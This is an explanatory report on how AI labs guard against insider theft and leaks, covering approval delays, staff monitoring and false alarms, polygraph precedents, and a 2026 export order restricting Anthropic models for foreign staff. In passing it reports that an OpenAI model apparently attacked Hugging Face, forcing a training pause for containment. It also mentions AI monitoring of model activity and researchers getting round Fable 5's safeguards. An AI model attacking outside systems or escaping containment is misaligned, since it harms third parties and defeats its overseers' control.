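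Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta would let only a core research team access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts access a critical-risk one. In the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. That month, xAI also sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files. An engineer leaving for a rival would also be a motivated non-state actor, although the files may not have been what xAI meant by critical model information.

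Labs' public promises mostly concern model weights. Need-to-know rules probably affect researchers' daily work more, but outsiders know about them mainly because anonymous staff have described them to journalists. The law may partly explain why the public promises focus on weights. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law and a European code of practice, both of which deal with catastrophic harm to the public, whereas a stolen training method would hurt the company first.

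### What waiting for approval could cost

The working time lost to an approval rule depends on how often people have to ask, how long they wait and how often the wait stops them from working. In an invented example, a team of ten researchers makes 20 requests a week, and each takes six working hours to approve. In 30 per cent of cases, the researcher can do nothing useful while waiting. The team loses 20 × 0.3 × 6 = 36 hours a week, or 9 per cent of its 400 working hours. If a colleague on call answered within half an hour, the loss would fall to three hours, less than 1 per cent, without any change to the rule.

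If the lab made permissions expire after a day instead of a week, and requests rose fivefold to 100 a week, the team would lose 180 hours a week, or 45 per cent of its time, with the original six-hour wait. No lab would put up with that for long. Approvers would more likely start agreeing to everything, and the second person would stop being much of a check. Reading every request properly, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 17 hours a week.

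Anthropic had trouble with a different kind of human review, the vetting of training environments. By spring 2026 it was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed flags from the automated monitors, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic does not say that overwork caused those mistakes, but more review requests would probably not have helped.

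The calculation leaves out idle chips, experiments that nobody tries because requesting access is a nuisance, and the loss of chance exchanges between teams. Reuters reported that labs' comparatively open research practices encourage creative work and help with recruitment, according to EconoTimes. A quicker approval system would not restore the benefits that compartments take away. However, researchers can plan ahead and request access to several things at once, which would make the true loss smaller than the example suggests.

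### Can labs afford to slow down?

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition rules out many of these access controls. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. His view fits what the staff who spoke to Reuters said about management's priorities.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to emails seen by The New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

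But OpenAI later paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". DePue's claim is therefore false if taken literally, because a leading lab gave up speed for security while still competing with its rivals.

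A weaker version, that labs put speed first until something goes badly wrong, fits OpenAI's behaviour better. It fits Anthropic's less well, since Anthropic moved engineers and researchers to security in April without a public incident forcing it to. However, this is Anthropic's own account, published only after its models had caused trouble. Slowing down may also have been easier in August because OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some of their work, so neither was slowing down while the other continued at full speed.

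Most of OpenAI's August delay came from work to contain its own models, whereas DePue was talking about foreign adversaries. Managers have a stronger incentive to accept delays for containment than for secrecy, because a model that attacks another company causes immediate public embarrassment, while a spy's theft of a training method may never be discovered. The containment work probably also made OpenAI harder to steal from, but this does not show that OpenAI would have accepted the same delays to stop spies alone.

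Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much access controls slow research. The available figures are for computing used in related security work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Neither figure measures how long researchers wait for permission or how often they repeat work another team has already done. A lab could measure the slowdown by introducing a control in some teams a few months before others and comparing how long their experiments take.

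## What does monitoring staff achieve, and what does it cost?

Even a lab that tightly restricts access must let some people open its most valuable material. To catch those who misuse that access, labs record what employees do on company systems and premises, and analyse the records for signs of theft or leaks. Unlike approval rules, this monitoring seldom delays anyone's work. But it casts suspicion on innocent people, and many people dislike being watched.

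### How staff monitoring works

Almost everything a researcher does on a work computer leaves a record, including logging in, opening files and sending messages. Labs copy these logs into one searchable store, called a SIEM (security information and event management system). Data loss prevention (DLP) software monitors the routes by which files leave, such as email, USB sticks and personal cloud accounts. It can block a transfer or only report it. A report is of limited use if nobody reads it promptly. xAI says it discovered Xuechen Li's alleged copying 17 days later.

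User behaviour analytics, or UEBA, looks for changes in what people do. If an engineer who normally opens 50 documents a day opens 3,000 in one night, the software sends an alert. A researcher who has just joined a new project may set off the same alert. The software also struggles to detect someone who took the job in order to steal, because it has no record of innocent behaviour to compare with (Athow and Hale, 2026, *‘A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline’*). Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company also warned that states or competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. In that case, the software might detect a change in behaviour.

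Door badges and cameras record where people were, and these records are more useful alongside computer logs than alone. Comparing badge scans with login locations might have caught the false scans that hid Linwei Ding's absence from Google.

An alert is only a starting point for an investigation. Anthropic's job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* says the investigator then examines the logs, using Claude to speed up the work, and interviews employees or anyone else involved, in cooperation with the legal and personnel departments. Anthropic has also sought investigators who can extract evidence from iPhones, Android phones and Macs. It matters a good deal to researchers whether such searches are limited to company devices or include personal phones.

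In its advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI lists writing, measuring and tuning detection rules among the duties, along with balancing preventive controls against "user friction". OpenAI therefore recognises that security can get in the way of work, but it does not specify in the advertisement how much friction is acceptable.

### Former spies on the payroll

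Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

These numbers do not measure how many people monitor staff. Counterintelligence can include tracking outside hackers, which is the main task in a threat-intelligence engineer job that Anthropic was advertising in November. Both companies have also grown, which may explain part of the increase. Still, Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles concerned with its own employees, and the company confirmed to the Financial Times that it monitors for insider risk.

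OpenAI has raised its requirements as well. In early 2024 it sought an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, a job it presented as part of its commitments to the White House. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), OpenAI's recent advertisement for a senior investigator asks for eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers a base salary of up to $500,000. The recorder in its conference room may have sped up this hiring, but it cannot have started it, because OpenAI was already hiring in early 2024.

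### Hunting for the source of a leak

After a leak, investigators know what got out and can look for the people who had access to it. OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT for this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites a report in The Information based on one source. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the model, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The model searches for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them.

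Such a list is useful only if it is short. If an executive announced the news at a company-wide meeting, everyone is on the list, and even a list of three people doesn't show which of them talked. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. But OpenAI has dismissed people over confidentiality, including three researchers in October 2026 who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

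Meta warned employees in January 2025 that it would take action against leakers, possibly including dismissal, and someone promptly leaked the warning (Pringle, 2025, *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel*). In February the company said it had dismissed roughly 20 people after an investigation and expected to dismiss more (eNCA, *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*). The investigation shows that a company can identify leakers, but Meta would have to publish the number of leaks before and after the dismissals to show whether they reduced leaking. These leaks also went to journalists and mostly concerned company news, so they are little evidence of whether monitoring would catch a spy.

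Leaks can make a company less open even without new security rules. TechSpot reported that Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that "we try to be really open and then everything I say leaks", and that he would no longer discuss some subjects with them. If monitoring had stopped the leaks, he might have kept discussing those subjects.

### Recording staff to train AI models

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The company wants the recordings to teach its models how to use a computer, although the software resembles an extreme form of security monitoring. Models still had trouble with tasks such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to a staff memo reported by Reuters and described in Fortune (2026).

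Several employees called Meta's programme to train AI on staff data "dystopian", and RTÉ reports that US staff cannot opt out. Their anger is poor evidence of how researchers feel about security monitoring, because few people would object to the programme and to security monitoring for the same reasons. An employee may accept that the company logs file downloads to catch thieves, but resent helping to train software that could replace them. In Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, describes a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work".

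Meta says it will not use the recordings in performance reviews, but that promise does not rule out using them in a leak investigation. The recordings could also become a target for theft, since screenshots of engineers' work are likely to contain some of the secrets security staff are trying to protect.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious. Its monitoring software flags 80 per cent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags four of the five insiders and about 250 innocent people. Only 1.6 per cent of those flagged are malicious. This is far better than guesswork, since only 0.1 per cent of all staff are malicious. But insiders are so rare that even a small error rate among honest staff produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of those flagged to be malicious, the false alarm rate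 would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

A lab can combine the software with a second signal, such as unusual badge use. The table assumes that the second signal is as accurate as the first.

| When the lab investigates | Insiders found, out of 5 | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first signal alone | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
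| On either signal, if they are independent | 4.8 | 487 | 1% |
| Only on both, if they are independent | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Only on both, if 30% of innocent people who trigger the first also trigger the second | 3.2 | 75 | 4% |

Requiring both signals removes most of the false alarms but also misses more insiders. The improvement is much smaller if the same innocent cause triggers both. For example, a researcher with a conference deadline may download many files and work in the office at three in the morning. Adding more measures of unusual activity therefore helps less than adding a different kind of evidence, such as an undisclosed job with a competitor.

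If the 5 per cent false alarm rate is monthly, and one month's alarms are unrelated to the next month's, about 46 per cent of honest employees will set off at least one alarm in a year.

The harm depends on how the lab follows up on the alerts. Checking the logs behind 254 alerts, at two hours each, would take about 500 hours, or a quarter of one investigator's year, and most of the innocent people would never know they had been flagged. If the lab instead interviewed everyone flagged, one employee in twenty would learn that the company had suspected them of theft.

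The odds are better when a lab investigates a known leak. Suppose 40 people had read a leaked document, one of them leaked it, and the lab applies the same test to all 40. The test has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the leaker and flags about two innocent people on average, so someone it flags has a 29 per cent chance of being the leaker. If only eight people had read the document, the chance would be 70 per cent. Need-to-know access therefore makes monitoring more accurate and limits what an insider can take. But a 30 per cent chance of blaming the wrong person is still high, and the calculation no longer holds if one of the eight told a friend, who then told a journalist.

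### Polygraphs at the US weapons laboratories

AI companies are hiring from intelligence agencies, and they may also be advised to adopt those agencies' methods. Huxiu reports that Michael Evanoff, security chief of the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, advises companies whose work affects national security to check recruits' finances and social media, and to use a polygraph (lie detector) if necessary. He also favours regular financial checks after hiring. A 1988 federal law bars most private US employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but the government's experience with them is still useful evidence about mass screening of scientists.

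In 1999 the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him for the government's treatment of him. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy proposed polygraph tests for employees with access to its most sensitive material. In October 1999 Congress made testing compulsory and extended it to 13,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

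A polygraph records things like heart rate while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used 57 studies to estimate how accurate polygraphs are. All the studies concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file. Polygraphs did much better than chance in these tests but were far from perfect. Security screening relies on vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may not be sure of the answer, so the council judged that polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in screening.

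The council then worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Examiners have to choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails. If they set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, about 200 for each spy caught. If they set it to spare nearly all the loyal employees, 39 of them fail, but eight spies pass. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

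The council did think polygraphs could deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. Computer monitoring might deter thieves for the same reason. But the council warned that too much faith in polygraphs could make agencies careless about other precautions, and that a trained spy might learn to beat them.

Monitoring has an important advantage over the polygraph because an investigator can check the result. The council found no test more accurate than the polygraph to give people who failed it, so it said agencies should treat failure as a reason to investigate, not to punish. When software flags a large download, an investigator can check which files the employee copied and whether their project needed them. The same proportion of false alarms therefore does less damage, provided that someone makes those checks before accusing anyone.

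There is some evidence that the security campaign hurt the laboratories. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed Los Alamos in 2000, found that morale and productivity had suffered badly. They blamed the combined effects of the Lee affair, a wildfire and an FBI investigation into missing hard drives, in which agents questioned staff and polygraphed some of them, so it is impossible to say how much harm the polygraphs did by themselves. There is less evidence on recruitment and retention. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled people who failed a polygraph or feared failing one, but it didn't estimate how many. Suspicion of Chinese-born scientists after Lee's arrest may also have discouraged people from joining or staying, but that effect is distinct from the effect of monitoring all staff.

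Congress told the Department of Energy to rethink its polygraph programme in light of the council's study. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding and abolishing polygraph screening among the options.

### Stress, satisfaction and rule-breaking in other workplaces

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in jobs unlike AI research. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

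| Outcome | Samples | Participants | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 |

These average effects are small. A correlation of −0.10 means roughly that if a company monitored half its workers, 45 per cent of the monitored workers would be more satisfied than the typical employee, compared with 55 per cent of the rest. The effects also vary widely between workplaces. The true correlation with satisfaction probably ranges from about −0.37 to 0.17, judging by the spread that Siegel and colleagues report, so monitored staff may be more satisfied in some workplaces.

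*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) drew on 94 samples with 23,461 workers and reached similar conclusions. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did find that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. A security team cannot be completely open, because a thief who knows exactly what triggers an alert can avoid triggering one. But the team can still tell staff what it records, who may read the records and when it searches phones.

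Monitoring can improve performance in some jobs. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found that call quality was better when workers' performance was assessed more often. But the employers in that study were measuring what they wanted to improve. Software that looks for stolen files does not measure research quality, so there is little reason to expect it to improve the research.

The link with rule-breaking is more troubling for a lab, since monitoring is meant to prevent it. Siegel and colleagues' review included a 2021 paper by Thiel and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them admitted to more misconduct, such as taking unapproved breaks and stealing office equipment. Because employers may simply monitor places where people misbehave, the team also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half that they were under surveillance,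 then gave everyone a chance to cheat on a task. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers attributed this to people taking less responsibility for their own conduct when they feel controlled, and the effect was weaker when they felt fairly treated.

These results are more relevant to careless employees than to spies. A researcher who resents the rules might move files to a personal laptop to save time, or not bother to report a colleague's odd behaviour. Nothing in them suggests that monitoring turns employees into spies, since someone who cheats on a small task because they feel mistrusted is very different from a paid agent copying a training method.

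### How far this applies to AI researchers

Much of the evidence comes from students doing short tasks and from call centres. In one experiment, participants put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The average age of participants in Siegel and colleagues' review was under 29, and half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Laboratory experiments found no link between monitoring and stress, but studies of real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. Perhaps five minutes is too short for monitoring to cause stress. The correlation may also arise because employers monitor jobs that are stressful for other reasons, and most of the workplace studies cannot rule this out.

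The type of monitoring may matter more than the type of worker. Monitoring was more strongly linked to lower satisfaction when workers had performance targets (−0.25) than when they didn't (−0.08, too small to distinguish from zero in these data). The link was stronger still when the system gave workers feedback on their work (−0.31). A security system that only raises an alert when something looks wrong sets no targets and gives no feedback. On this evidence, most researchers might hardly notice it, and it would mainly harm the people whom investigators question.

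Researchers are used to deciding for themselves how to work, and may mind losing that freedom more than call-centre staff, who have less of it. Some will see monitoring as a sign of distrust, but others will welcome it, like the OpenAI employees who, according to AsiaOne, had complained for years that the company's security was too weak.

A small fall in satisfaction could also matter more at an AI lab, because a dissatisfied researcher can often get a well-paid job at a competitor. Yet close monitoring doesn't always drive skilled people away. The US National Security Agency, which monitors its staff closely and gives them polygraph tests, was losing a little under 6 per cent of its roughly 36,000 employees a year in early 2017 (The Star, *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears*, 2017). The rate had been rising since 2009, but officials who worried about an exodus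 mainly blamed a reorganisation and the agency's poor relations with President Trump. Applicants to an intelligence agency know about the polygraph, and those who object to it presumably work elsewhere, whereas many AI researchers joined their labs before the monitoring expanded.

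## What happens to foreign researchers when access depends on nationality?

A lab can apply monitoring and need-to-know lists equally to American and foreign employees, but US export law treats the two groups differently. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to forbid Anthropic from giving its two newest models to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

### How showing something to a colleague can be an export

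The Export Administration Regulations control what US companies may send abroad, including civilian technology with military uses. For some items and destinations, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It may also need one to share technology within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a rule that treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a chip design needs a licence for China but not for Britain, an engineer in San Francisco needs a licence to show it to a Chinese colleague but not to a British one.

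US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) do not count as foreign persons, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas and staff in foreign offices. When rumours spread in June that the order had locked the researcher Andrej Karpathy out of Anthropic's models, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* pointed out that he has a green card and was exempt.

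The rule also applies only when there is a "release" of the technology. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that an engineer who works directly with model weights probably receives controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. Someone who only types a prompt sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. On this reading, the rule could stop a foreign researcher from handling a model's weights but not from prompting the model.

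The regulations exempt published research and widely distributed software, so a lab can discuss a method from a public paper with any employee. If the method were secret and the government decided to control it, the lab might need a licence to share it with foreign employees. Publishing less could therefore make it harder to employ foreign researchers. This is mostly hypothetical for now, because the Biden administration's plan to put model weights on the control list never took full effect before the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

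### What the June order required

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence for any export of either model, including a deemed export, "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026). A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

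The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and officials feared that outsiders would use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because Lutnick had made it so broad, not because of anything an employee had done.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

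On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The legal bar on foreign staff had lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 for Fable 5.

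The order's effect on Anthropic's foreign staff is less clear. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) says that the order shut foreign engineers out of models they had helped build, but gives no source for this. Anthropic's statements describe cutting off customers and users but don't specify whether American employees kept internal access. If they did, the order split research teams by immigration status, but if Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, foreign staff lost no more than their colleagues. Either way, staff who lost access to the newest models could still use older Claude models.

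Messages seen by The New York Times suggest that staff were mostly confused. According to longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), which reproduces a summary of the Times report, managers first told workers that the problem was foreign companies' access and later that it was a vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked. Others worried about the company's planned stock market listing or suspected that the administration was picking on Anthropic. None of the quoted messages is about foreign colleagues losing access, and none mentions resigning. But a few messages from a company of about 3,000 people cannot show how its visa holders felt, and few people would change jobs over a restriction that ended within three weeks.

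A longer ban could have done more damage, because labs increasingly use their best models to do research. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted on the blog thezvi, pointed out that employees who were not "US persons" would be unable to use Fable or Mythos. He called the order "plausibly" the first regulation of AI systems that help to improve AI, though an accidental one. Foreign researchers without those models might keep their jobs but work more slowly than colleagues who could use them.

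### Whether the government could do it again

The Commerce Department has often sent companies private letters telling them that they need a licence to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Those letters usually name the buyers who cause concern, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

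In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in the legal basis. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does little to explain a ban on Canadians. BIS had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now. The firm also describes a lawsuit in which an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

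These objections are strongest for people who only use a model. They would be much weaker for a foreign engineer who works with the weights, because giving someone the weights looks far more like handing over technology. A narrower order, limited to weights and to citizens of a few countries, would probably be easier to defend in court and would affect almost only lab staff.

Commerce has not conceded that it overstepped, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The State of AI, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said that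 OpenAI was still trying to work out what the order meant for other labs. A researcher on a visa who is choosing between jobs in San Francisco and London now has to consider the risk of losing access overnight, even if it never happens again.

### Screening foreign staff

Labs could prepare for such rules by deciding who may see what. Before the arrest at OpenAI, Just Security published a proposal that labs adopt technology control plans, which chipmakers, defence contractors and universities already use to employ foreign staff. A plan sets out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions, and covers physical and computer security, screening, training and regular self-checks. Under such a plan, a Chinese engineer might work on most of a lab's products while the lab applied for a licence to show them one restricted training method.

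Such a plan requires the lab to separate the restricted material from everything else, which is hard with a shared code repository like OpenAI's. Although need-to-know access causes researchers trouble, it could therefore let a lab keep foreign staff whom it would otherwise have to exclude from much more than the restricted material.

In October 2026, the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, gave supporters of screening a new example. Michael Evanoff recommends checks on finances and social media, which need not depend on nationality. There is a reasonable case for paying some attention to foreign ties, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its control, and an American company may struggle to verify a career spent abroad.

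Alfozan's case, however, shows one reason nationality is a poor test. He was weeks from a citizenship interview, so he presumably had a green card. If so, he was not a foreign person under the export rules, and neither the deemed-export rule nor an order like June's would have restricted his access.

Nationality is also an imprecise test. If 2,000 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example were foreign nationals, including four of the five malicious insiders, excluding every foreign national from sensitive work would stop four insiders and shut out 1,996 innocent people. The monitoring software in that example also caught four insiders but flagged only about 250 innocent people. Asking all staff about outside jobs and foreign funding would be more precise. Those questions would have been relevant to Linwei Ding, though he might have lied.

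US law also limits how far a lab may restrict jobs by nationality on its own initiative. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many green-card holders because of their citizenship status. The Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin, and it protects visa holders too. A lab may generally decline to sponsor work visas, but it may not reject an American because she was born in China, and it would risk a lawsuit if it hired British visa holders while rejecting Chinese ones. An employer may hire only citizens where a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but export rules seldom do. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had made unlawful demands of green-card holders during export checks, such as requiring a foreign passport.

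OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations that it had favoured temporary visa holders over US workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case*. The Justice Department alleged that OpenAI kept certain jobs off its website, advertised them on late-night radio and made people apply by post, so that it could sponsor existing visa holders for permanent residency. The case involved fewer than ten positions, and OpenAI disagreed with the findings. The deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents, so a lab that wants to protect its foreign researchers from another order like June's has a strong reason to sponsor them, but it must give American applicants a fair chance at the same jobs.

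### How many researchers this could affect

Foreign-born people make up a large part of the American AI workforce, though the available figures measure this indirectly. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

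These shares overstate how many people a deemed-export rule would cover, because many who studied abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents. They are also several years old and include universities as well as companies. Still, they suggest that a rule aimed only at Chinese nationals could affect a substantial share of a lab's best researchers, and that suspicion of all Chinese-born staff would affect many more.

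### The China Initiative

The closest precedent with measured effects comes from universities. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft benefiting China. Prosecutors charged some academics with hiding ties to Chinese institutions rather than with theft, and several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

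In *Caught in the crossfire* (PNAS, 2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 200 million scientific papers to find scientists with Chinese names who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. About 900 left in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from roughly half to two thirds.

The team also analysed a survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 per cent of the scientists surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

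The departures had been rising for years before 2018, while Chinese universities were offering returning scientists better pay and laboratories. The pandemic and tighter visa rules then overlapped with the prosecutions. The data therefore cannot show how many people left because of the China Initiative. The survey is better evidence of fear, although frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer it, and those who think about leaving may not resign.

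A later study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), compared ethnically Chinese researchers with others as tensions between the United States and China grew. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enrol in a US doctoral programme, and those who did enrol became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The study also estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent.

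In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied a related campaign, in which the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, investigated scientists' foreign ties from 2018. They followed more than 113,000 scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the measure included their papers' influence. This comparison rules out a general fall in international science as the explanation, but not every difference between working with China and working with, say, Germany. Some of the loss may also have come from ending useful collaborations rather than from fear.

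If a lab's researchers of Chinese origin made up 38 per cent of its staff and their output fell by 2 to 6 per cent, total output would fall by about 1 to 2 per cent. That would be a modest loss if the suspicion prevented a major theft, but a waste if it prevented nothing. The estimate is only a rough guide to a company, because it is based on academics who apply for federal grants and publish freely, and it leaves out the people who never come.

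Most leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who were already in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) traced 100 who were working at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions six years later. Good salaries, computing power and settled families may have outweighed whatever fear they felt. This evidence suggests that suspicion is more likely to put off newcomers than to drive out established researchers, so a lab that counted only resignations would miss much of the damage.

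### China's limits on its own researchers

China has also restricted its AI researchers, mainly by discouraging them from going abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal details of China's progress, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations. The Journal described this as guidance rather than a ban. Those who travelled had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return.

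Controls at DeepSeek were apparently stricter. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some of their passports. Holding passports prevents employees from attending foreign conferences or interviewing in person at foreign labs, but it does not stop them from sending files or joining another Chinese company.

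Nobody has published a measurement of how these travel limits affect recruitment. They may deter few of the people DeepSeek usually hires. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had trained and worked only in China. About a quarter had at some time been affiliated with a US institution. The second group presumably has more to lose from a travel ban, since its members have colleagues and perhaps family abroad. A Chinese scientist in California may also hesitate to accept a job that could make it hard to return to the US.

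The effect on retention is even harder to judge, because taking passports may keep researchers at a company they would rather leave. Low attrition at DeepSeek would therefore be poor evidence that its researchers accept the controls.

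## Have labs published less, and is security the reason?

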